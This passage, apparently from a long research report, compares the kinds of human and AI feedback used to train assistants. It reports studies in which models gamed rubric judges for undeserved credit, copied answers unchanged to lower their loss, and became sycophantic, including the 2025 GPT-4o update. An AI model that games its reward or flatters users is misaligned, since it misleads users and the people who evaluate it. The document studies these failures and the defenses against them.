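NVIDIA collected critiques on a much larger scale. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries wrote critiques of 50 to 250 words. Each critique had to begin by stating how helpful the answer was, from "not" to "perfectly", so it also contained an absolute rating. As with HelpSteer2, the team kept only the three judgments of each answer that agreed most, because an early look at the data had suggested that an annotator who disagreed with all the others was usually wrong. The paper does not report the cost per critique.

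Other annotators then edited the answers to fix the problems. At first many ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that followed the critiques hardly changed the length.

A model trained to imitate the good edits learned a shortcut, often returning the original answer unchanged. People had kept most of the original words, so copying the answer gave a low loss. To discourage this, the team trained the model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies.

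The finished system drafts an answer, writes critiques and edits the draft. In March 2025 it scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, by generating many drafts, critiques and edits. DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model of the time, scored 92.3. This shows that critiques can help a model while it is answering, but not that they make better training data than pairwise choices.

### Rubrics compared with ratings

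Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested rubrics against absolute ratings. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. Another model, GPT-4o mini, used these criteria to score a small model's answers during training. For comparison, they trained the same small model on GPT-4o mini's plain ratings from 1 to 10.

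On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, training with rubrics gave scores up to 31% higher in relative terms. A second experiment, trained and tested on HealthBench questions, helps to explain the gain:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
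| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the rubric's advantage over plain ratings therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, which doesn't require a rubric.

The rubric versions in the table also resembled ratings, because the judge read the criteria and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores gave slightly weaker results overall in the main experiments.

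HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it may favor models trained with them. Similarly, in the study by Bansal and colleagues, testing by pairwise choice favored the reward model trained on such choices. On multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's taste matters little, rubrics' relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7%. Rubrics may be less useful for people. The lawyers tested by Yang and colleagues took more than twice as long per verdict with rubrics and followed the intended order less often.

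Gunjal and colleagues also removed all criteria about faults to avoid, and the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make, and that listing what a good answer should contain is much easier.

### Meeting the rubric without improving the answer

Some researchers expect rubrics to make shortcuts harder to exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a single overall score leaves room for shallow features to influence the rating, and that explicit criteria narrow these loopholes. In the best test so far, many loopholes remained.

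In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. They trained one version on verdicts from GPT-4o mini, a weak judge, and another on verdicts from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria. At regular intervals, the team counted how many of the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit the whole panel judged unmet.

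| Training judge | Medicine, share rejected | Science, share rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. The model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training, then fell by a quarter of what it had gained.

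The cases of undeserved credit fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. In the second, the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied. In the third, the answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point. The stronger judge made a seventh as many of these mistakes, in about the same proportions.

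A strict judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

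The weighting of the criteria may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to things it should avoid. During training, the model met a larger share of the criteria for what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and a slightly smaller share of those for what to avoid. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes how a model can satisfy a safety criterion by adding a stock line about seeing a doctor. Human-written rubrics have a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight in HealthBench on things to include.

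These results don't prove that the lopsided rubrics caused the decline, because nobody retrained the model with more balanced ones. The judges without a rubric were also AI models. Still, AI judges often favor longer answers, and these preferred the shorter ones. Having to rate conciseness separately may have made them stricter about length.

### Proposed defenses

A better judge is the simplest defense against undeserved credit, but it costs more. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to behave as if it had read the rubric. Its correlations with the panel's scores were 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 training steps of when they did, whereas the training judge's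 scores kept rising almost to the end. Because the method starts from the rubric, it probably can't detect a problem that the rubric omits.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to one fixed list. Every 20 steps, the researchers compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge on unfamiliar questions. They also check the model's performance on the full rubric, because a defense that just slows learning would reduce gaming too. The method doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks, so if none of them checks accuracy, the model could still put the Eiffel Tower in Lyon.

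*RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins, and could be combined with dropout. Defenses like these are easier to test when we know exactly what the model is exploiting, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in the judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They can then see when the model starts to exploit the bias and whether an AI agent reading the training logs notices.

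### Rubrics that reward agreement

A rubric's wording can also contain the shortcut. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose study also audits human preference data, tested this with rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, deliberately looking for values likely to cause problems.

The researchers started with 3,602 values and groups of values from a catalog of real conversations with AI. Claude 4 Sonnet estimated how likely each was to make a judge reward sycophancy, and 2,072 scored at least 3 out of 5. The researchers narrowed these to 200 using both the score and how common each value was. For each of the 200, Claude considered 20 pairs of replies, each pair containing one sycophantic and one appropriate reply, and predicted which a judge who prized that value would choose. The researchers took the 50 values most strongly linked to the sycophantic replies, grouped the near-synonyms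 and kept 20.

Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasized it and one that suppressed it in favor of its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to explicitly rewarding it. The rubric that emphasized social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The one that suppressed it rewarded factual corrections even when they caused friction. Each rubric was a short paragraph, and the judge gave a single score from 1 to 5, so this was an absolute rating with detailed instructions.

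The team trained a small Llama model separately with each of the 40 rubrics, then tested it on 3,328 messages designed to invite undue agreement. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time when trained to emphasize the values and 36.93% when trained to suppress them, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral rubric did so 37.89% of the time, so about two thirds of the gap came from emphasizing the values and the rest from suppressing them.

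The gap was small but appeared in all 20 values, and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This fits the theory by Shapira and colleagues that stronger training pressure amplifies a small tilt in the reward.

When the team repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random from the original collection, the gap went in both directions. Emphasizing self-expression rather than suppressing it increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing clinical precision or realistic expectations reduced such agreement. The 2.95-point gap therefore applies to values selected for their link to sycophancy, and a typical rubric could just as well make a model less sycophantic.

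## What recommender systems learned from stars, thumbs, clicks and comparisons

Most of the judges discussed so far were paid annotators, volunteers or AI models. Recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or posts, rely on feedback that ordinary users give while using a service. Their designers have used stars, thumbs, clicks and comparisons for decades, and researchers have measured the errors in each.

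### One viewer, four records

Suppose a viewer loves one film, quite likes a second, and scrolls past a third without noticing it.

| Record | What the viewer does | What the record leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars | Gives the first film 5 and the second 4 | How generous she is with stars |
| Thumb | Thumbs up for both | That she prefers the first |
| Click in a list | Clicks the first film | Whether she saw the others, and whether she enjoyed the one she clicked |
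| Comparison | Picks the first over the second | Whether she liked either |

*Rating*, a study of rating scales, describes how the news site Digg featured articles that users voted up, Facebook filtered its feed by likes, and Netflix used ratings of one to five stars to recommend films.

People make some comparisons without being asked. *Improving recommendation systems*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, points out that a shopper who takes one of three products from a shelf has made a comparison. But the shopper may not have looked at all three, and a user who clicks on one item may not have looked at the others either.

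### How often people contradict their own stars

People who rate the same films more than once often give them different ratings. In one set of tests, a person's two ratings of a film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars (measured as a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight). Both ratings contain noise, so the noise in a single rating is smaller by a factor of 1.41, or roughly 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

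That noise limits how accurate any prediction can be. Even a perfect estimate of a viewer's average opinion of a film would miss her next rating by about half a star. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, ended in 2009 with a winning entry whose error was about 0.86 stars. If Netflix's members were as inconsistent as the people in the tests, between a fifth and a little under half of the winner's squared error was noise that no software could have removed.

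### A displayed prediction pulls the rating

Many sites also bias ratings by showing users a predicted rating. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had people re-rate films. Without a prediction, people were highly consistent. When the site showed a prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

These people may have half forgotten the films and used the number as a reminder. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) therefore asked people to rate something they had just seen. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction of their own rating.

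| When and how people saw the prediction | Average rating if it was 4.5 | Average rating if it was 1.5 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull toward a number. It was about as strong when people saw the prediction after the episode as before it, so it probably affected how they chose a rating more than how funny they found the show.

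The anchoring effect seemed weaker, with a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.70, when the researchers described the system as a tentative prototype. But each group had about 30 people, so the difference could be chance. The later journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), concludes that anchoring does depend on how reliable the system seems.

Two further experiments used a real recommendation algorithm and shifted its predictions. In the first, viewers rated television shows about half a star higher when the predictions were raised by 1.5 points than when they were lowered by the same amount, while unaltered predictions had no measurable effect. In the second, 61 people each saw predictions for jokes shifted by various amounts, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of shift. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer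 Views and Behaviors*, a talk at the Dutch research institute ERIM, reports that displayed recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay.

Anchoring makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a joke a 3, but the system shows a predicted rating of 4. At the rate found in the joke experiment, they would give it 3.35 instead, and the system's apparent error would fall from 1 to 0.65. The system then learns from the distorted rating.

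A comparison would cancel this pull only if the system overestimated both jokes equally.

### One early upvote

Other people's judgments can also act as an anchor. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias* on a news site where users could see each comment's current score and vote it up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers chose some at random and gave each a single upvote or downvote as soon as it appeared.

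In one experiment, researchers added an upvote to some comments on a site and a downvote to others. The first reader of a comment with the added upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average than comments left alone. The added downvote had no lasting effect because other users offset it with upvotes. The site didn't sort comments by popularity, so the added upvote couldn't have raised scores by moving comments up the page.

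A hundred votes given in public are therefore worth less than a hundred private ones. The total also depends on how many people saw the comment. To address this, *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used votes to rank 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, comparing each answer only with others to the same question. This removes the advantage of a popular question, but an answer that got a lucky early vote keeps its lead.

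They then asked language models to write answers at four levels of popularity. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, popular answers tended to have more emotion and memorable phrasing, and those with explicit reasoning were, if anything, slightly less popular. When the team trained software on the models' answers to predict popularity, its predictions correlated slightly negatively with the real rankings (−0.04 to −0.10). The models didn't necessarily fail, because votes don't show which answers are right, and an answer with more evidence may be better.

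### Clicks follow position

Clicks are easier to collect than votes, since users make them anyway. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first one much more often.

The first result may simply have been better. To test this, the team recruited 22 more students and altered the results for some of them, either swapping the top two or reversing the whole page. None of the students suspected anything. The average click was on position 2.66 with the normal order and 4.03 with the reversed order, and clicks per search dropped from 0.80 to 0.64.

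Reversing the page would have left the average position of clicks at 2.66 if only position mattered, and raised it to about 8.3 on a page of ten results if students had kept clicking the same pages wherever they appeared. The average actually rose by about a quarter of that difference. This fraction is a rough guide, because the groups were small and a student who finds a good enough page near the top has no reason to look for a better one below. Still, the clicks clearly reflected both relevance and position.

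Joachims and colleagues describe two biases that make it hard to treat a click as an absolute judgment that a page is good. Students trusted Google's ranking and clicked highly ranked results even when they had looked at a more relevant one. They also judged each result against the others on the page, so a click on the best of ten poor results looks the same as a click on an excellent one.

Their solution was to treat clicks as comparisons. Eye tracking showed that people mostly read down the page. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%, but the fourth in only 48%. So when someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the software records that they preferred it to those two, and records nothing about the results below it. These preferences agreed reasonably well with the rankings of judges who had seen the same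 results in random order. The follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that such comparisons also hold between results from successive searches, when a user rewords a query.

The method works because the losing result had the better position. Someone who trusts Google's order and still skips the top result probably has a good reason. This reduces the bias without making the user less sensitive to relevance, unlike the coarse ratings that hide both shortcuts and real differences.

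Recording a preference only when someone clicks a result and skips one above it throws away a lot of data. A click on the first result produces no pairs, even if that result was perfect. And since the lower result wins every recorded pair, a program that reversed the order of every page would match all the pairs. One way around this is to swap neighboring results at random in some searches, so that each is sometimes the lower one and can win.

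### Netflix gives up its stars

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumb up or down. The company said that members in its tests had given 200% more ratings with thumbs than with stars. It also thought that stars confused people. Members tended to rate like critics, giving high marks to films they admired and lower ones to films they enjoyed watching. Many also mistook the stars on the screen, which were a personal prediction, for an average of everyone's ratings. Netflix replaced those stars with a percentage match.

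A thumb takes less time than a star rating but predicts less about what someone will like. One star rating has five possible values, while thumbs for three films have eight possible combinations. Three times as many thumbs could therefore give Netflix more information in total, even though it knew less about any one film. The extra ratings don't mean that recommendations improved, and the percentage match could itself anchor people's ratings.

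Thumbs ratings didn't separate the films a member liked from the ones they loved. A member who used to give one film four stars and another five now gave both a thumbs up. In April 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs up for favorites, explaining that members' feelings could go beyond like and dislike. This in effect brought back a rating scale, with three steps instead of five.

As with whole-number ratings, a thumb can hide a small bias in one person's verdict, but the bias reappears in the totals.

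### Comparing films instead

Noisy star ratings are a poor way to work out which of two films someone prefers. If a viewer's opinions of two films truly differ by half a star, noise as large as that in the re-rating tests would put the films in the wrong order about 18 to 27% of the time, before any rounding. Asking the viewer directly which film they prefer might be more accurate.

Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011), in *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, had people both rate and compare items, then repeat the task later. Comparisons were almost 20% more stable than ratings. *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011), by the same researchers, gives the interval between sessions as 15 days and summarizes several studies of films and television series with more than 200 participants. People liked comparing and found it easier than rating, but felt that ratings gave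 them more control.

Some of that stability may come from comparisons recording less detail than ratings. If a viewer lowers one film from 5 stars to 4 and still gives another film 2, she still prefers the first. A comparison with a tie option also has only three possible answers, which leaves fewer ways for her answer to change.

When someone preferred one film to another, their ratings matched that choice 92.5% of the time. Agreement was much lower in Bansal and colleagues' experiment on AI answers, but there different people gave the ratings and the choices, and they were judging text they had only just read. When Jones and colleagues' participants called two films equal, their ratings were equal in just 42.7% of cases. Either noise in the ratings had separated films that people liked equally, or people had called the films equal despite a small preference.

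Jones and colleagues favor the first explanation, because a fixed scale doesn't suit everyone. They built a ranking from each person's comparisons, with as many levels as the answers required. The number of levels ranged from three to nine, with a median of five. Someone who thinks in three levels has to make arbitrary distinctions on a five-star scale, while someone who thinks in nine has to give the same rating to films she likes to different degrees. Some of this variation could be noise, since one stray comparison can add a level.

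In one of the studies, fewer than half of the participants gave contradictory preferences that formed a cycle in a three-minute session. Most of these cycles involved a tie. A viewer may notice no difference between A and B or between B and C and still prefer A to C, because the two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

Comparing every pair is impractical for a catalog of films, so Jones and colleagues suggest choosing each new pair to settle the most uncertain place in the ranking. *From "I like" to "I prefer" in Collaborative Filtering* reports that in first experiments, recommendations based on comparisons did as well as those based on ratings, and sometimes better.

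### Using both

The simulations by Fageot and colleagues suggest using ratings to find the good items and comparisons to order them. The Chinese social network RedNote now collects both kinds of feedback for its AI search, which writes answers from users' posts and web pages. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts score each answer in detail and also rank answers in pairs. RedNote uses these judgments to calibrate the AI judges that score answers during training.

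To limit anchoring, RedNote also has one group of experts score answers without seeing the AI judge's reasoning, while another group sees the reasoning and the evidence it cites. The second group can catch errors that sound plausible, but may trust the judge too much. When the groups disagree, senior experts decide. Hiding the AI judge from everyone would avoid anchoring, but the experts would miss errors that its reasoning helps them find.

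The training reward then depends on absolute scores:

reward = gate × usefulness

The gate combines scores for factual grounding, basic quality and format, roughly by taking their geometric mean. If the three scores are 1, 1 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.70 but their geometric mean is 0.46. One serious failure therefore cuts the reward by more than half, however useful the rest of the answer is. A pairwise win couldn't serve as this gate because it doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable.

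In a live test, the share of searches that met RedNote's measure of valid use rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. The whole training method was new, so the test can't show whether the mixture of formats caused these gains.

### What carries over to AI answers

A company that hires judges can easily guard against anchoring and herding by hiding the AI's score and the other judges' verdicts until each person has answered. The experts who rated news summaries in Narayanan's data had seen one another's scores before their second round, so their agreement may partly reflect the same herding effect as the early upvote. The company can also easily randomize the order of the answers when there are only two.

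A recommender chooses among films that already exist, whereas training on feedback changes an assistant's answers. If people rate films slightly higher for a handsome poster, a recommender will show them more films with handsome posters, but the films themselves don't change. An assistant trained on ratings that favor compliments can put one in every answer. Studios and headline writers do adapt to what gets clicks, but they have to make each new film or headline. Training can change an assistant's answers on every subject at once.

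A bias of 0.2 stars may therefore be tolerable in a recommender and serious in a reward model.

A viewer who enjoys a film isn't mistaken about enjoying it, so if she gives it the same rating two weeks later, that is reasonable evidence that the rating is right. But a user who is wrongly told that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 may be just as pleased with the answer two weeks later, so a repeated rating is not good evidence that the answer is correct. Sycophancy is hard even to define for film recommendations, because pleasing the user is most of their purpose.

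If judges tend to favor longer answers, a company could borrow the trick used with clicks and keep only the pairs in which the shorter answer won. Each of these pairs would be more trustworthy, since the judge presumably had a good reason for the choice, but a reward model trained on them would learn that shorter is always better. A search engine could likewise learn to reverse its rankings. Search engines can avoid this by moving a page to a different position, which leaves the page itself unchanged. Shortening an answer, however, usually removes some of the content that the judge was supposed to assess.

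## What preference datasets and chatbot users' votes reward

Chatbots produce records much like those of recommender systems. Users vote between two answers or click thumbs up or down, and companies have published some of the choices that paid annotators made. Nobody planted a compliment or an error in these answers to test its effect, so it is harder to tell why one answer won. But the conversations are real, and developers train on this kind of data.

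### What agreeing with the user is worth

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. All five had learned partly from human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers.

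They took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the crowdworkers' choices from these labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

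No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. A six-point advantage turns an even contest into 56 to 44, but these effects add up, so an answer with three such advantages would win 67% of the time.

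GPT-4 labeled which answer agreed with the user, but nobody labeled whether the user was right. The formula holds truthfulness constant, but only as GPT-4 judged it. If GPT-4 missed some errors and users were mostly right, the formula would count some of the preference for accurate answers as a preference for agreement.

### Convincing errors against corrections

Sharma and colleagues therefore also ran a test using claims known to be false. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy ones ("climate change is a hoax") to hard ones, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They graded difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. In every prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Each answer was a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, or a persuasive answer that agreed with the user.

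The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the answer that agreed with a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure reflects a preference for detail as well as for agreement, since a bare correction explains nothing. A correction with an explanation is a fairer comparison. The model usually scored it higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher in 45% of cases. Even this comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, according to another reward model.

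Crowdworkers then chose between the agreeing answers and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to pick the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from ignorance than from a wish to hear agreement. A different feedback format would not have given them the missing knowledge. For example, a rater who believes the sun looks yellow from space may give the agreeing answer a 7 just as readily as pick it from a pair.

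To test such a reward model, the team had a model attempt 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and kept the one with the highest reward. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the user. A perfect reward model, which always prefers the truth, would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of cases where no attempt contained a correction. The Claude 2 reward model did somewhat better when the conversation began with a request for truthful answers. It still scored answers in the same way, so the wording of the request can matter even when the format doesn't change.

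### Meta's audit of three datasets

The Meta study that tested rubrics for values such as supportiveness also checked whether people favored agreement in three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers playing the part of users. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from people who wrote their own prompts. In Community Alignment, a Meta dataset, annotators in five countries picked the best of four answers.

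Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 conversations from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI judge rated every answer on the seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For Community Alignment, they compared the chosen answer with each of the other three.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer's win rate, ties excluded |
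| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gap is the first column minus the third, in percentage points. Community Alignment's gap is small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs, and partly because the more agreeable answer won less often when they differed in agreeableness.

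A preference for agreement is only a problem if the user is wrong, so the team also divided the results by the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
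| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was strongest in HH-RLHF where agreement was appropriate or at least defensible, but in Arena it was strongest for invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Yet when Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, they slightly favored the less agreeable answer (−3.5), while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favored the more agreeable one (+6.7). Arena's preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

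An answer can be more agreeable without being sycophantic, for example by correcting the user gently. On the study's stricter measure, inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrink to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Chosen answers were also less likely to push back against a valid claim, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF and 4.1 in Arena. People's preference for agreeable answers is therefore partly a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when they are right.

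The AI judge is a weak point, because three different judges agreed on which of two answers was more validating only 54–61% of the time (kappa 0.29–0.41). All three still found a positive gap in every dataset, with the smallest in Community Alignment. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, but the figures for narrow groups of claims are much less reliable.

### Why the four-way choice can't take the credit

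Community Alignment differs from the other two datasets in its answers, annotators, instructions and topics, as well as its format, so we can't conclude that choosing among four answers protects against sycophancy.

The answers people choose from probably matter most. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they worried that chatbots' answers are too alike to reveal what people want. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might prefer an answer that draws on faith or a secular one, but if every answer is secular, you can't tell from their choice which they prefer. When the team sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained one that leaned toward traditional values. So they asked a single model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent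 diverse values", which raised the share to 60%.

Answers written this way differ in their values and advice, but they may treat the user's claim similarly. If a user says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, four answers could recommend four different ways to spend an afternoon there without any of them correcting the date. In Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and one model may correct users more often than the other. This would explain why 70% of Community Alignment's pairs were equally agreeable, compared with 52% of Arena's.

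The annotators and their task differed too. Zhang and colleagues balanced their annotators by age, gender and ethnicity in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to start conversations guided by their values. Someone who has just thought about their values may judge an answer differently from an Arena visitor who wants to know which chatbot is better. The conversations were also more personal. Of the conversations with a claim, 37% contained one about what the user is like, compared with about 10% in Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF.

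Language doesn't explain the small gap, which was only 0.7 points in the English conversations. But the American annotators favored agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, even though they used the same four-way format. That figure comes from 375 pairs, or only about 125 choices, since each choice produces three pairs. Isolating the effect of the format would require showing the same answers to similar people, in pairs for some and in fours for others.

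Another study shows that the differences annotators choose between depend on where the answers come from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained software to find recurring differences between the answers in a pair and had a language model describe each one. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the number of words constant. In two of their seven datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, annotators had received the same instruction about values. PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in what they recommended.

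Movva and colleagues also found a bias among Community Alignment's annotators: answers that were optimistic and left out criticism won 12 points more often. A reward model trained on this data might learn to favor cheerfulness much more than agreement with users. This possibility is consistent with research that found separate patterns for agreement and praise inside language models.

Answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or in the center. They probably lost because the topic was irrelevant to most of the prompts. The annotators were right to prefer answers that stuck to the question, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize answers about sustainability even when a user asks about it.

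### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

All three datasets in Meta's audit record choices between answers. The best-known case of sycophancy from absolute feedback is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

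OpenAI first explained the sycophantic GPT‑4o update in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, added that the update had, among other changes, introduced a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

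Simple arithmetic shows how several changes could have combined. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, and the reward from users' thumbs ratings scores it 0.8 points above.

| Version | Main reward's part | Thumbs' part | Flattering answer's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Thumbs get 20% of the weight | −0.24 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
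| Another change halves the main reward's penalty | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Both changes | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.04 |

Each change looks safe when tested alone, because the plain answer still gets the higher reward. When both changes are made, the flattering answer gets a slightly higher reward, and training can turn that small difference into habitual flattery.

Memory may have contributed too. The update also changed how ChatGPT used what it remembered about people, and OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message that invited undue agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average, and in GPT-4o it rose from about 28% to 46%. These increases occurred without new feedback or training, though their size may differ in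 real use because the profiles described invented people.

OpenAI called its assessment early, and neither post includes a test that removed only the thumbs ratings. The ratings probably played a part, but nobody outside the company can tell how large it was.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behavior looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone, but OpenAI went with the favorable test results. It has since promised to block a launch over problems with behavior or personality, even when the A/B results look good.

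The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during testing too. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on choices looked best when people also tested it with choices.

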